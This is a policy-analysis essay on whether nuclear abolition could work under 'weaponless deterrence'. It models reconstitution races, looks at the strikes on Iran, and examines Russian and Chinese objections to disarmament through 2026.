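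Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, developed the idea of "weaponless deterrence" after a 1978 conversation with William Shawn of The New Yorker, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*. Schell used the term in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. A treaty would ban the weapons but let states keep a defined readiness to make them again, so that, in his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". Anyone considering cheating would know that the threatened countries would rebuild too, and that the old balance of terror would soon return.

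Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, gives the fullest criticism of this idea. Schell insisted that a country's capacity to rearm must be able to survive any first strike. Ford doubts that most countries could meet this condition, especially against an opponent with advanced sensors and strike weapons.

His reason is that rebuilding is a chain of steps. A submarine on patrol is hard to find, but if it is out of service at a pier, with its missile in one store and its disassembled warhead in another, an enemy can stop the rebuilding by wrecking the workshop that reassembles warheads, the port, or the transport between them. Schelling similarly worried that storing warheads away from their missiles would give an attacker more points at which to disable the force.

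The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz are more hopeful, arguing that modern tunnelling could put rebuilding sites so deep that an attack on them would probably fail. Ford answers that a state would need the entire system to keep working, including the links between the tunnels and some way to deliver the finished weapons.

The three main writers start from different assumptions about whether a state's capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Schell assumes that a treaty could make this capacity safe from attack. Schelling expects every government to plan attacks on it. Ford thinks a few rich and sophisticated states might protect theirs.

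Ford's other criticism is that weaponless deterrence assumes states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. If a state wants them to offset a rival's stronger army, the rival's ability to rebuild its own arsenal would do little to discourage that state from rebuilding. The state might even prefer both sides having nuclear weapons again to being permanently weaker in conventional forces. Ford noted in 2010 that this point had received little attention in the literature.

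The weaker state might also rebuild too late to protect itself. If it needs a year to produce a bomb, it cannot threaten nuclear retaliation during a war that lasts two months. The theorist Kenneth Waltz worried about an aggressor that seizes some territory quickly and then dares its rearmed victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. In the bargaining model, the ability to rebuild restores some of the expected nuclear damage that deters an attacker, but only if the weaker state holds out long enough to finish a weapon.

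### A twelve-month race with invented numbers

Suppose that both states need 12 months to build a first weapon and begin on the same day. The stronger state bombs the weaker one's only weapons complex, which adds 9 months to its work. The first weapons appear in months 12 and 21, so the stronger state has a nine-month monopoly. For either state,

month of first weapon = starting month + building time + delay from enemy strikes

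and the monopoly is the weaker state's month minus the stronger state's. A negative result means that the weaker state finishes first.

| Change to the example | Stronger state's first weapon | Weaker state's first weapon | Stronger state's monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 21 | 9 months |
| The weaker state notices the race 3 months late | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| The weaker state's own strikes cause a 4-month delay | Month 16 | Month 21 | 5 months |
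| The weaker state has a slow hidden workshop that needs 15 months | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| The weaker state has a second full complex that the strikes miss | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| The weaker state starts secretly and the stronger one notices after 9 months | Month 21 | Month 21 | None |
| The weaker state starts secretly and the stronger one notices after 12 months | Month 24 | Month 12 | −12 months |

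Each month of secret work shortens the stronger state's monopoly by one month. The situation changes abruptly after twelve months, because the weaker state then has a weapon and the stronger one would have to bomb a nuclear-armed country, which it does not dare to do in the last row.

The weaker state therefore needs a nine-month head start just to draw level, so it would have to begin rebuilding before a crisis looked serious. Its rival, knowing this, would want to attack the rebuilding sites with non-nuclear weapons at the first sign of work. Hudson Institute's *nuclear deterrence with unusable weapons* warns about both the incentive to start early and the temptation to attack.

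Dispersal helps less than the table suggests if the sites depend on one another. Suppose rebuilding takes five steps, each at a single site, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of destroying any given site. The state can rebuild on schedule only if all five sites survive, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. With three interchangeable sites for each step, 15 in all, the chance that at least one site survives at every step is about 51 per cent. Raising that chance to 92 per cent takes six sites per step, 30 in all. These figures assume that each site's survival is independent of the others and that the surviving sites can still reach one another.

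Nine months might also understate the advantage. The stronger state could prolong its monopoly by using its first nuclear weapons on tunnels that its conventional bombs had failed to reach. Missile defence would prolong it too. If the stronger state had the 44 interceptors of the earlier example, it could stop 11 warheads, so the weaker state would need 12 to be sure of getting one through. At two weapons a month after its first, the weaker state would finish the twelfth halfway through month 27, about fourteen and a half months after its rival became a nuclear power.

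### The strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites in two wars since June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these attacks give some evidence of how bombing affects the industry needed to build them.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. It destroyed an above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz, hit uranium conversion facilities at Isfahan and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, twelve of them on an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawks at Isfahan.

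Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to years. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private American research group, judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, but listed what was left, including enriched uranium and centrifuges that Iran had not yet installed.

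These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it rebuilds its former industry. The hypothetical nine-month delay falls within the range of the estimates, but they vary too widely to confirm it.

The uranium was harder to deal with than the machines. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the war, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. After Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, inspectors could no longer check where the material was. The strikes therefore set back the programme but also made it harder to observe. In the example, these effects would lengthen both the delay and the time before a rival noticed new work.

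On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second and much larger war against Iran. Grossi said in March that he believed a little over 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was in tunnels at Isfahan. The ceasefire in April did not settle what would happen to it. The return to war shows that a state with control of the air can strike again. It does not prove that the first strikes had failed, because the United States and Israel had other aims too, including destroying Iran's missiles. An attacker that can impose another nine months' delay whenever it needs to can keep its monopoly for as long as it keeps finding the sites.

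### Why Russia would be a harder target

Iran had only a few major nuclear sites, all well known to inspectors, and Israel gained control of much of Iran's airspace within days. According to a 1993 RAND study that Ford cites, a non-nuclear military response to a new arsenal was conceivable in a state like North Korea, but very hard to imagine against China or Russia. Russia has far more territory and stronger air defences than Iran, and its workforce has maintained thousands of warheads. China has a smaller weapons industry than Russia, so it would probably be easier to delay, though still much harder than Iran.

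Either country could also hit back at American rebuilding sites. The United States has made this easier by concentrating its weapons work in fewer places since the Cold War. In *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (2010), Ford points out that a country planning to rebuild under attack would instead want spare plants spread over a wide area.

The conventionally stronger state might also be slower to rebuild nuclear weapons. Ford reports that Acton and two co-authors think Russia could probably make far more plutonium cores than the United States. The United States closed its core factory in 1989, delivered the first replacement core from a new plant in 2003 and did not approve one for use until 2007. If the United States needed 24 months to rebuild and Russia needed 12, American strikes that delayed Russia by nine months would still leave Russia three months ahead. The comparison of core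 production dates from 2010, and the United States has since been trying to expand its production. Production capacity also matters less if a treaty lets states keep the cores from their dismantled warheads, since they could then skip the slowest step.

### Protected sites and the alarm they would cause

A race to rebuild nuclear weapons gives a conventionally weaker state another reason to refuse abolition, because it might be unable to recover its deterrent just when it needed one. A Russian government might worry less about this than a Chinese one, but neither could be confident of what American sensors and bombs would be able to do several decades after it signed a treaty.

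Such a state might agree to disarm only if it could keep a rebuilding system that would survive an attack. In the example, it would want about 30 sites, preferably deep underground, each with trained staff and stocks of material. This would look to its rival much like a plan to break the treaty. The staff would also have to practise, and Ford warns that inspectors might struggle to tell a drill from real rearmament. A drill during a crisis could start a race to rebuild.

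Secrecy would protect the sites better than concrete, but a treaty could not allow it because inspectors need to know where the sites are. An attacker could also use the inspectors' records to target them. The American scholar Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on such "virtual arsenals", concluded that verification and survivability trade off fairly directly, and he was not sure anyone could resolve the conflict. Ford finds it very hard to see how a treaty could give all the former nuclear powers the same rebuilding time, partly because equal times would mean little unless the treaty also dealt with the long-range precision weapons that could disrupt rebuilding.

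## Russia's objections and how far they explain its policy

Russian officials have complained about American precision weapons and missile defence for more than two decades. These complaints are consistent with the argument that conventional weakness keeps Russia from accepting abolition. But a government that simply wanted to keep its nuclear weapons would also have reason to make them, so it helps to compare the complaints with what Russia has demanded, built and done.

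### Nuclear doctrine since 2000

According to Gormley, Russia's national security concept of 2000 treated heavy reliance on nuclear weapons as a temporary measure until the country had its own precision weapons. If so, Russia should have relied less on nuclear weapons as its conventional weapons improved. One way to check is to track Russia's declared threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

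| Russian policy | Conventional attack that could bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| 2000 | A large-scale attack in a situation critical to national security |
| 2010 to 2020 | An attack that threatens "the very existence of the state" |
| 2024 | An attack that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

The 2010 change fits the security concept because it raised the threshold for nuclear use. Russia's 2014 military doctrine went further by introducing "non-nuclear deterrence", the idea that conventional weapons could provide some of the deterrence. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (Kacprzyk, 2024) explains that Russia lowered the threshold again in 2024 and extended it to Belarus. Russia had many more precision missiles by then than in 2010, so acquiring them had not been enough to reduce its declared reliance on nuclear weapons.

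Kacprzyk's bulletin for PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gives two reasons for the 2024 revision: Russia's conventional forces had become weaker, and Moscow wanted to frighten NATO governments out of supporting Ukraine. The first supports the argument about conventional weakness, but the second has more to do with a war that Russia itself started.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024, sets out the current policy. It directs nuclear deterrence at potential adversaries that have weapons of mass destruction "or significant combat capabilities of general purpose forces", meaning conventional forces. Because of the "or", the United States would still qualify as a target of Russian nuclear deterrence if it gave up every nuclear weapon but kept its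 conventional forces.

The policy also lists ten dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter. At least six would remain if every nuclear weapon disappeared. These include missile defence, "high-precision non-nuclear and hypersonic weapons", strike systems in space, the expansion of alliances and large military exercises near Russia's borders.

Two of the conditions under which the policy allows nuclear use closely match a conventional disarming strike. One is an attack on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The other is reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the Russian border. But these conditions permit nuclear use and do not require it. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 arguably came close to meeting the first, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

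### The reply to Obama's 2013 offer

In Berlin in June 2013, Barack Obama proposed cutting New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads by a third, to about 1,033 for each side. He also called for reductions in tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons that New START did not cover.

According to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, Moscow refused to go further unless the talks also covered missile defences and long-range precision weapons and included other nuclear powers. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *U.S. Military Advantages and the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) adds conventional forces in Europe and weapons in outer space to the list. Russia also refused to hold talks on tactical weapons until the United States removed about 200 nuclear bombs from Europe.

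Since 2011, Russia had been asking for a treaty guaranteeing that American missile defence interceptors would not be directed against its strategic forces. It wanted the treaty to limit the number, speed and location of the interceptors. This would have amounted to a new Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Republicans in the Senate would have blocked it. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation paper, Russian officials understood this.

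The cut itself would have done little to weaken Russia's ability to get past American defences. The United States planned to have at most 44 suitable interceptors by 2018, while Russia already had 68 around Moscow. If a first strike destroyed 67.5 per cent of Russia's warheads, as in the earlier example, about 335 of the 1,033 would survive. On the same assumptions, the 44 interceptors would stop 11, and more than 320 would get through. At the old limit of 1,550, about 490 would have got through. Either number would be enough to destroy every large American city.

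So the forces of 2013 do not explain the refusal. A Russian planner could reply that the United States might later have hundreds of interceptors, and that Russia could demand limits more easily before giving up warheads than afterwards. This is a reasonable bargaining argument even if Russia was not in danger at the time.

Later events gave some support to Russia's concern about weapons in space. In 2013 the American military had no serious plans to put strike weapons there, and the Böll paper found it unclear what worried Moscow. In 2025 Donald Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, including interceptors in orbit. The interceptors may never work, but Russia was right that nothing prevented Washington from changing its plans.

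### From the end of New START to the Shenzhen summit

On 8 May 2025, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the fullest official account of the fear of a disarming strike. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) describes a two-stage attack. Precision weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, would hit the opponent first, and missile defences would then intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". According to the statement, this approach creates "hardly surmountable obstacles" to considering nuclear arms control and disarmament.

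Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, compares the 2025 joint statement with one from 2019, which said briefly that American missile defence would harm the strategic balance. The 2025 statement is much longer and explains how it would do so. It also condemns American allies for buying long-range missiles, which suggests that limits on the United States alone would not satisfy Moscow. But the two governments never promise to give up nuclear weapons if the threats they describe go away.

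New START expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with data exchanges and inspections to check compliance. Russia had already suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Putin said the two countries had signed such treaties in a "climate of trust" that no longer existed, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). The Trump administration called the treaty obsolete because it left out China.

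In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for another year if Washington did the same. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo the arrangement, but he did not ask the United States to sign limits on them first. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Russian speaker complained that Washington had turned down Moscow's proposals for what should follow New START, according to Mail.ru.

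This offer shows that Russia attaches its conventional demands to reductions below the New START limits. Russia signed the treaty in 2010 although it put no limits on missile defence and only acknowledged in its preamble that offensive and defensive weapons are connected. Fifteen years later Russia was willing to stay at the same numbers on similar terms. This fits a government that thinks 1,550 warheads are safe against precision weapons and interceptors but is less sure about 1,000. It also fits a government that does not want to go lower and finds an equal ceiling with the United States useful.

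On 20 May 2026, in Beijing, Putin and Xi issued another joint statement. According to the Miami Herald's *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*, they called Golden Dome an "obvious threat to strategic stability", described plans for missile strikes to "decapitate and disarm the enemy" as highly destabilising, and criticised Washington for letting New START lapse. The same day, Russia released footage of its troops loading what it said were nuclear warheads onto mobile missile launchers during a major exercise.

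Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. The rest of it dealt with matters such as UN reform and oil production.

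The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks soon, whether with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. He thought the summit could become a starting point, but said nuclear risks cannot be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability. With new military technologies constantly appearing, he said, it would be "rash" to reduce stability to the nuclear factor. He said Russia would not drop this part of its position.

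A few days later, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a Russian law journal that a massive non-nuclear attack that caused catastrophes would make a "preventive nuclear attack" by Russia possible. He added that Putin would weigh the consequences carefully (reported in Cole, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, 2026). Medvedev makes such threats regularly, and they are not official policy. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said more calmly that nobody could overestimate the importance of Russia's land, sea and air nuclear forces in present conditions, according to Life.ru's *Песков заявил о возросшей важности ядерной триады России*. By the end of November, neither man had announced a change in Russia's position.

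The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could test that position in a small way. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries could agree to notify one another before launching missiles. Russia already has such agreements with both of the others, so a three-way version would require almost nothing new of it and would not affect the conventional balance. If Moscow insisted on settling missile defence before agreeing even to this, it would be hard to believe that fear of a disarming strike was the reason.

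### Evidence that the fears are genuine

Russia's demands about missile defence and precision weapons have hardly changed since at least 2011, despite changes of US president and periods of better and worse relations. That consistency alone is fairly weak evidence that the demands are sincere, because a government inventing excuses could also stick to the same ones.

Russia's spending is better evidence of its concern about missile defence, because feigning that concern would be expensive. In 2018 Putin unveiled six new weapons, several of them designed to get around American missile defences. One was a nuclear-powered cruise missile, meant to fly long enough to approach from an undefended direction. Russia would have had little use for such a missile if it believed that its ordinary missiles would always get through. The programmes have suffered delays and technical problems, as Cole reports,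 but Russia has kept paying for them. Prestige and the interests of weapons designers may explain part of this spending, as they do in other countries.

The war in Ukraine has given Russia more reason to depend on nuclear weapons. Russia has lost a great deal of equipment and many experienced soldiers, and Finland and Sweden have joined NATO since the invasion. Russian generals are probably more worried about the balance of conventional forces with NATO in 2026 than they were in 2021.

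These losses cannot explain Russia's refusal in 2013, though. Most European members of NATO were then cutting their defence budgets, the United States was withdrawing its last main battle tanks from Europe, and Russia had begun a large programme of military modernisation. The conventional balance in Europe was moving in Russia's favour, yet Russia still would not accept a one-third cut. Any explanation based on conventional weakness therefore has to rely mainly on Russia's fear of long-range weapons and interceptors, or on the balance it expected much later.

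### Whether the demands are a pretext

Some Western analysts suspect that Russia links nuclear cuts to other weapons as an excuse to avoid them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation paper reports this suspicion without endorsing it, but some of Russia's conduct supports it.

In March 2013 the United States cancelled the last stage of its planned missile defence system in Europe. That stage had worried Moscow most because its interceptors would have been fast enough to engage long-range missiles. The next month American officials proposed an agreement to exchange information about both sides' missile defence programmes. Yet two months later Russia gave Obama its discouraging reply. Moscow could say that it wanted a treaty because Washington had cancelled the interceptors over cost and technical problems and might revive them. Still, if the interceptors had been the main obstacle, one might have expected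 Moscow to show some relief.

Russia's demand to include other nuclear powers has also changed over time. In 2013 it wanted them all in the process. By May 2026 it was supporting China's refusal to join American-Russian talks, although China's arsenal had more than doubled since 2013. Russian officials have nevertheless pushed for Britain and France to join multilateral talks. The demand looks more like a position that Moscow adjusts to suit its alliances than a fixed security requirement, though a military planner might defend it by saying that British and French missiles are aimed at Russia and Chinese ones are not.

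Some of the conditions for talks are political. In June 2026 Ryabkov said that a full dialogue on strategic stability would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков*, 2026). Gazeta.ru reported that foreign minister Sergei Lavrov had said after New START's expiry that Russia would be ready to talk once Washington's general approach became clear. RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that on 20 October Peskov called for the dialogue to resume and Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming it. The two statements are compatible if Moscow wants talks but also wants something in return, such as concessions on Ukraine.

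Washington has also contributed to the deadlock. It broke off an earlier dialogue on strategic stability after the invasion of Ukraine, and it has never offered Russia binding limits on both missile defence and precision weapons in return for deep nuclear cuts. Nobody knows how Moscow would respond to such an offer, which is the main reason the argument about pretexts has lasted so long. The Böll paper said the United States should make concessions only after Russia gave some sign that it would negotiate seriously, while Russia wanted the concessions in a treaty before it would discuss further cuts.

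It is also possible that Russia's fears are real but that it would refuse abolition even if they were addressed. Its arsenal gives it equal standing with the United States, and any large reduction would make it look more like Britain or France. Officials who want to keep that status could block reductions without inventing a danger from precision weapons, by insisting on the most demanding remedy for it.

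### Nuclear threats and the war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, Russia has been the attacker rather than a weaker state trying to avoid attack, and it has used nuclear threats to discourage NATO from intervening. Its 2024 nuclear policy treats an attack on Russia by a non-nuclear state with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both. This description closely fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers, and Putin approved the policy as Ukraine was beginning to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia.

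Conventional weakness also helps explain Russia's nuclear threats, since Russia would have less need to threaten NATO if it could defeat NATO's forces without nuclear weapons. But the threats protect Russia's freedom to use force against a neighbour as well as its own territory, and Moscow would lose that freedom under abolition even if it were certain that nobody would ever attack Russia.

The bargaining model can show the difference. In the earlier example, the weaker state did not have to concede anything after abolition if its rival's chance of winning was only 0.65. Suppose arms control reduced the chance to that level, but the weaker state valued its freedom to coerce a neighbour at 20. It would still lose that 20 through abolition. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war would be worth only 10, so the state would refuse abolition even though it no longer had any reason to fear an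 attack.

Russian leaders would reject this description. They say that NATO's expansion forced them to act in Ukraine and that the war is defensive. Someone who believes them will attribute the 20 to conventional weakness too. But Russia invaded a country that was not about to attack it, which is strong evidence that the war is not defensive and that no limit on American weapons could fully compensate Russia for giving up its arsenal.

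Russia's nuclear threats have not worked completely. Ukraine's allies eventually supplied tanks, fighter aircraft and missiles that they had at first refused to send, but they have not sent their own forces to fight. A Russian leader could easily conclude that NATO might have done so if Russia had no nuclear weapons.

### The Oreshnik missile and conventional substitutes

Russia also builds the kind of weapons it complains about. It was developing hypersonic glide vehicles and new cruise missiles when it objected to American ones in 2013, and it has since fired large numbers of precision missiles at Ukraine. The complaint looks hypocritical but could still be sincere, because a state can fear a weapon it also wants to own. A treaty limiting such weapons would now constrain Russia's own forces too.

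Russia first used the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile with several warheads, on 21 November 2024, two days after Putin approved the new nuclear policy. It hit the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with conventional warheads. On 10 December Putin told a meeting in Moscow that Russia now needed to improve the Oreshnik more than its nuclear doctrine. In the translation in TASS's *Oreshnik missiles to eliminate need for nuclear weapons, Putin says*, he said that a sufficient number of such weapons "will actually eliminate the need for the use of nuclear weapons". In a more cautious translation in Romanenko (2024), *Putin said that Oreshnik missile minimizes need to use nuclear weapons*, he said that the missiles put Russia "on the verge of virtually eliminating" that need.

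Taken at face value, this is the idea Gormley found in the 2000 security concept, that Russia would rely less on nuclear weapons once it had good enough conventional ones. According to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the talk about the Oreshnik might signal a move away from nuclear threats.

Putin's remark was about using nuclear weapons, however, and a country can expect never to use its nuclear weapons and still want to own them. He was also exaggerating what the missile can do. He had claimed that several Oreshniks fired together would match the force of a nuclear weapon, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin says Russia may deploy Oreshnik ballistic missiles in Belarus in 2025* (2024) reports. Suppose that one missile delivers a tonne of metal at 3 km per second. The energy of the impact is

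½ × 1,000 kg × (3,000 m/s)² = 4.5 billion joules

or about as much as 1.1 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes, so it would take nearly 14,000 such missiles to equal it. Filling the warheads with explosive would roughly double the energy of each missile and leave the comparison much the same.

A conventional Oreshnik might replace a nuclear weapon against a few targets, such as a bunker or an air base, if it were accurate enough. It could not replace the threat to destroy a country, which is what makes attacking Russia so dangerous. A missile of this class, with a range of up to 5,500 km, also could not reach Washington from Russian territory. Russia could use it to threaten America's European allies, which might discourage some of them from letting their bases be used for an attack.

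In May 2026 Putin pointed out that the Oreshnik, on combat duty since 2025, can also carry nuclear warheads, according to Mail.ru's *Путин напомнил о возможностях «Орешника» после испытания ракеты «Сармат»*. This makes it a poor example of a conventional weapon replacing nuclear ones. It would also complicate an abolition treaty, because letting Russia keep the missiles with conventional warheads would leave it with the delivery system for a rebuilt nuclear force, while banning them would take away one of the few conventional weapons that Putin has described as a substitute for nuclear ones.

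## China's objections and how far they explain its policy

Unlike Russia, whose written policy directs its nuclear weapons at rivals with strong conventional forces, China says that its nuclear weapons have no role in conventional war. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first since its first nuclear test in 1964. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, repeats that promise "at any time and under any circumstances". If China would keep this promise, American conventional superiority should not make it refuse abolition, because it would lose no protection against a conventional attack by giving up weapons it would never use to answer one.

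### What Beijing asks for

The white paper was China's first on arms control in twenty years, according to *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025). In it, the government says the countries with the largest arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. The other nuclear powers would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", and these should lead to a treaty to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons.

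The white paper gives no number at which conditions would be ripe. Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, came closest to giving one in July 2020, when he said China would happily join talks if the United States came down to the Chinese level. At the start of 2026 that would have meant cutting the American stockpile from 3,700 warheads to 620, or by 83 per cent. If China builds up to 1,000 and stops there, the required cut shrinks to 73 per cent, but the build-up also gives Americans a reason not to make it.

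At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in spring 2026, China's arms control chief blamed the world's insecurity on one power "obsessed with supremacy" (Sun, 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*). The later *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) set out more detailed demands. China wanted an end to missile defences that undermine strategic stability and the withdrawal of nuclear weapons stationed abroad. It also wanted all nuclear powers to declare that they do not intend to keep nuclear weapons forever, and to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use.

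China applies its demand for deep cuts unevenly. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" must cut drastically, as translated in Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Russia has the largest arsenal by most estimates, but Li clearly meant the United States, because he went on to quote its ambition to have the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent".

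Li also asked states to stop placing strategic weapons close to other nuclear powers, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech. The white paper likewise objects to American intermediate-range missiles in Asia. Apart from these missiles and missile defence, Beijing makes very few demands about conventional weapons. The white paper's passage on nuclear disarmament does not mention conventional forces, whereas Moscow has demanded limits on long-range precision weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

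Beijing has nevertheless left itself room to raise the subject later. In its national report to the conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports disarmament on the principle of "undiminished security for all". A Chinese negotiator could argue that abolition violates this principle if it leaves China vulnerable to a stronger conventional power.

### No first use and conventional attack

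In the bargaining model, if everyone believes a no-first-use promise, then q, the chance of nuclear use after a conventional attack, is zero. War is then worth 65 to the stronger state both before and after abolition. The weaker state loses nothing by disarming, since its nuclear weapons never protected it against a conventional attack.

The result changes if the stronger state doubts the promise even slightly. With the same invented numbers, expected nuclear damage above 15 deters an attack, and N is 1,000, so American leaders would hold back if they saw more than a 1.5 per cent chance that China would break its promise. They could easily see that much risk in a government that was losing a major war. China's nuclear weapons would then deter conventional attack despite the promise, and abolition would remove this protection.

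Chinese strategists seem to be aware of this. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, studied Chinese writing on nuclear strategy and concluded that Beijing was allowing limited ambiguity about its no-first-use promise so that it could deter a conventional attack on its nuclear forces without building many more weapons. They expected only a modest expansion, but the arsenal has since more than doubled.

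China's fear of a disarming strike gives it good reason to avoid having only a small number of warheads while the United States keeps its precision weapons and missile defences, and to keep its warhead locations secret. That fear is a much weaker reason to refuse abolition, because a disarmed China would have no nuclear force to attack. American missiles could still hit China's weapons plants if countries raced to rebuild their arsenals, but Chinese officials do not raise this in their public statements on disarmament.

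Some Chinese may have worried about abolition itself. Perkovich and Acton reported private doubts about whether it would suit China while the United States kept its conventional lead. Private remarks can be franker than official speeches, but these are more than fifteen years old and date from a time when China's navy and missile force were much weaker.

Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese major general, titled his response in the same 2009 volume *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons: Why Not Outlaw Them First?* Governments dealt with chemical weapons in that order, banning their use in 1925 but not agreeing to ban possession until 1993. China had already sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in January 1994, when its conventional forces were far behind America's.

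A state that relied on nuclear weapons to offset an opponent's stronger army would not want to outlaw their first use, and NATO and Pakistan both refused to do so. China's 1994 draft treaty banning first use is therefore some evidence that it feared American nuclear weapons more than American conventional ones. The evidence is not strong, because China could be fairly sure that the United States would reject the treaty.

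### Answers to Trump's calls for three-way talks

Donald Trump has repeatedly asked China to join the United States and Russia in talks on "denuclearisation". In August 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic" (Blackburn, *China rejects joining Trump-proposed denuclearisation talks with US and Russia*, 2025). He said the Chinese and American arsenals were "not at the same level at all" (Dawn). The ministry also said the two countries' strategic environments and nuclear policies were different (TRT World, *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*, 2025).

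The refusal in February 2026 was slightly softer: joining negotiations would be "neither fair nor reasonable" at "this stage", according to Global Times' *Neither fair nor reasonable to ask China to join nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2026). In May, Trump raised the subject with Xi Jinping in Beijing and told reporters that he got "a very positive response". Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit. On 16 October the foreign ministry again said that the United States must first meet its special responsibility to disarm, according to China Radio International's Korean service.

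A month later in Shenzhen, Xi agreed to a dialogue with Trump and Putin on reducing nuclear risks. He said nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time" (Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026)), but he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission. A host's courtesy seems a likelier explanation than a change in position, since two Chinese officials had made the demand a month earlier.

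Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks Beijing to stop building nuclear weapons, it asks whether he will cut his arsenal by 2,000. If this is accurate, China is asking for less than Fu Cong did in 2020. A cut of 2,000 would leave the American stockpile at 1,700, nearly three times the size of China's. But Trump was speaking loosely, and no Chinese official has confirmed the figure.

In all these answers, Chinese officials mostly compared nuclear arsenals. When Beijing broke off earlier talks with Washington in July 2024, it instead cited American arms sales to Taiwan. These sales affect the conventional balance by making the island harder to invade. But Beijing objects to them mainly because it regards Taiwan as its own territory, and it did not claim that they made nuclear disarmament unsafe.

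Some contacts continue out of public view. Officials of the five recognised nuclear powers met in New York in early October. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials said they had also been talking to China about its build-up and an alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020. CNN reported that China had offered reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, which would have been a striking change for such a secretive country, but senior Chinese officials denied making the offer.

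### The size and speed of the build-up

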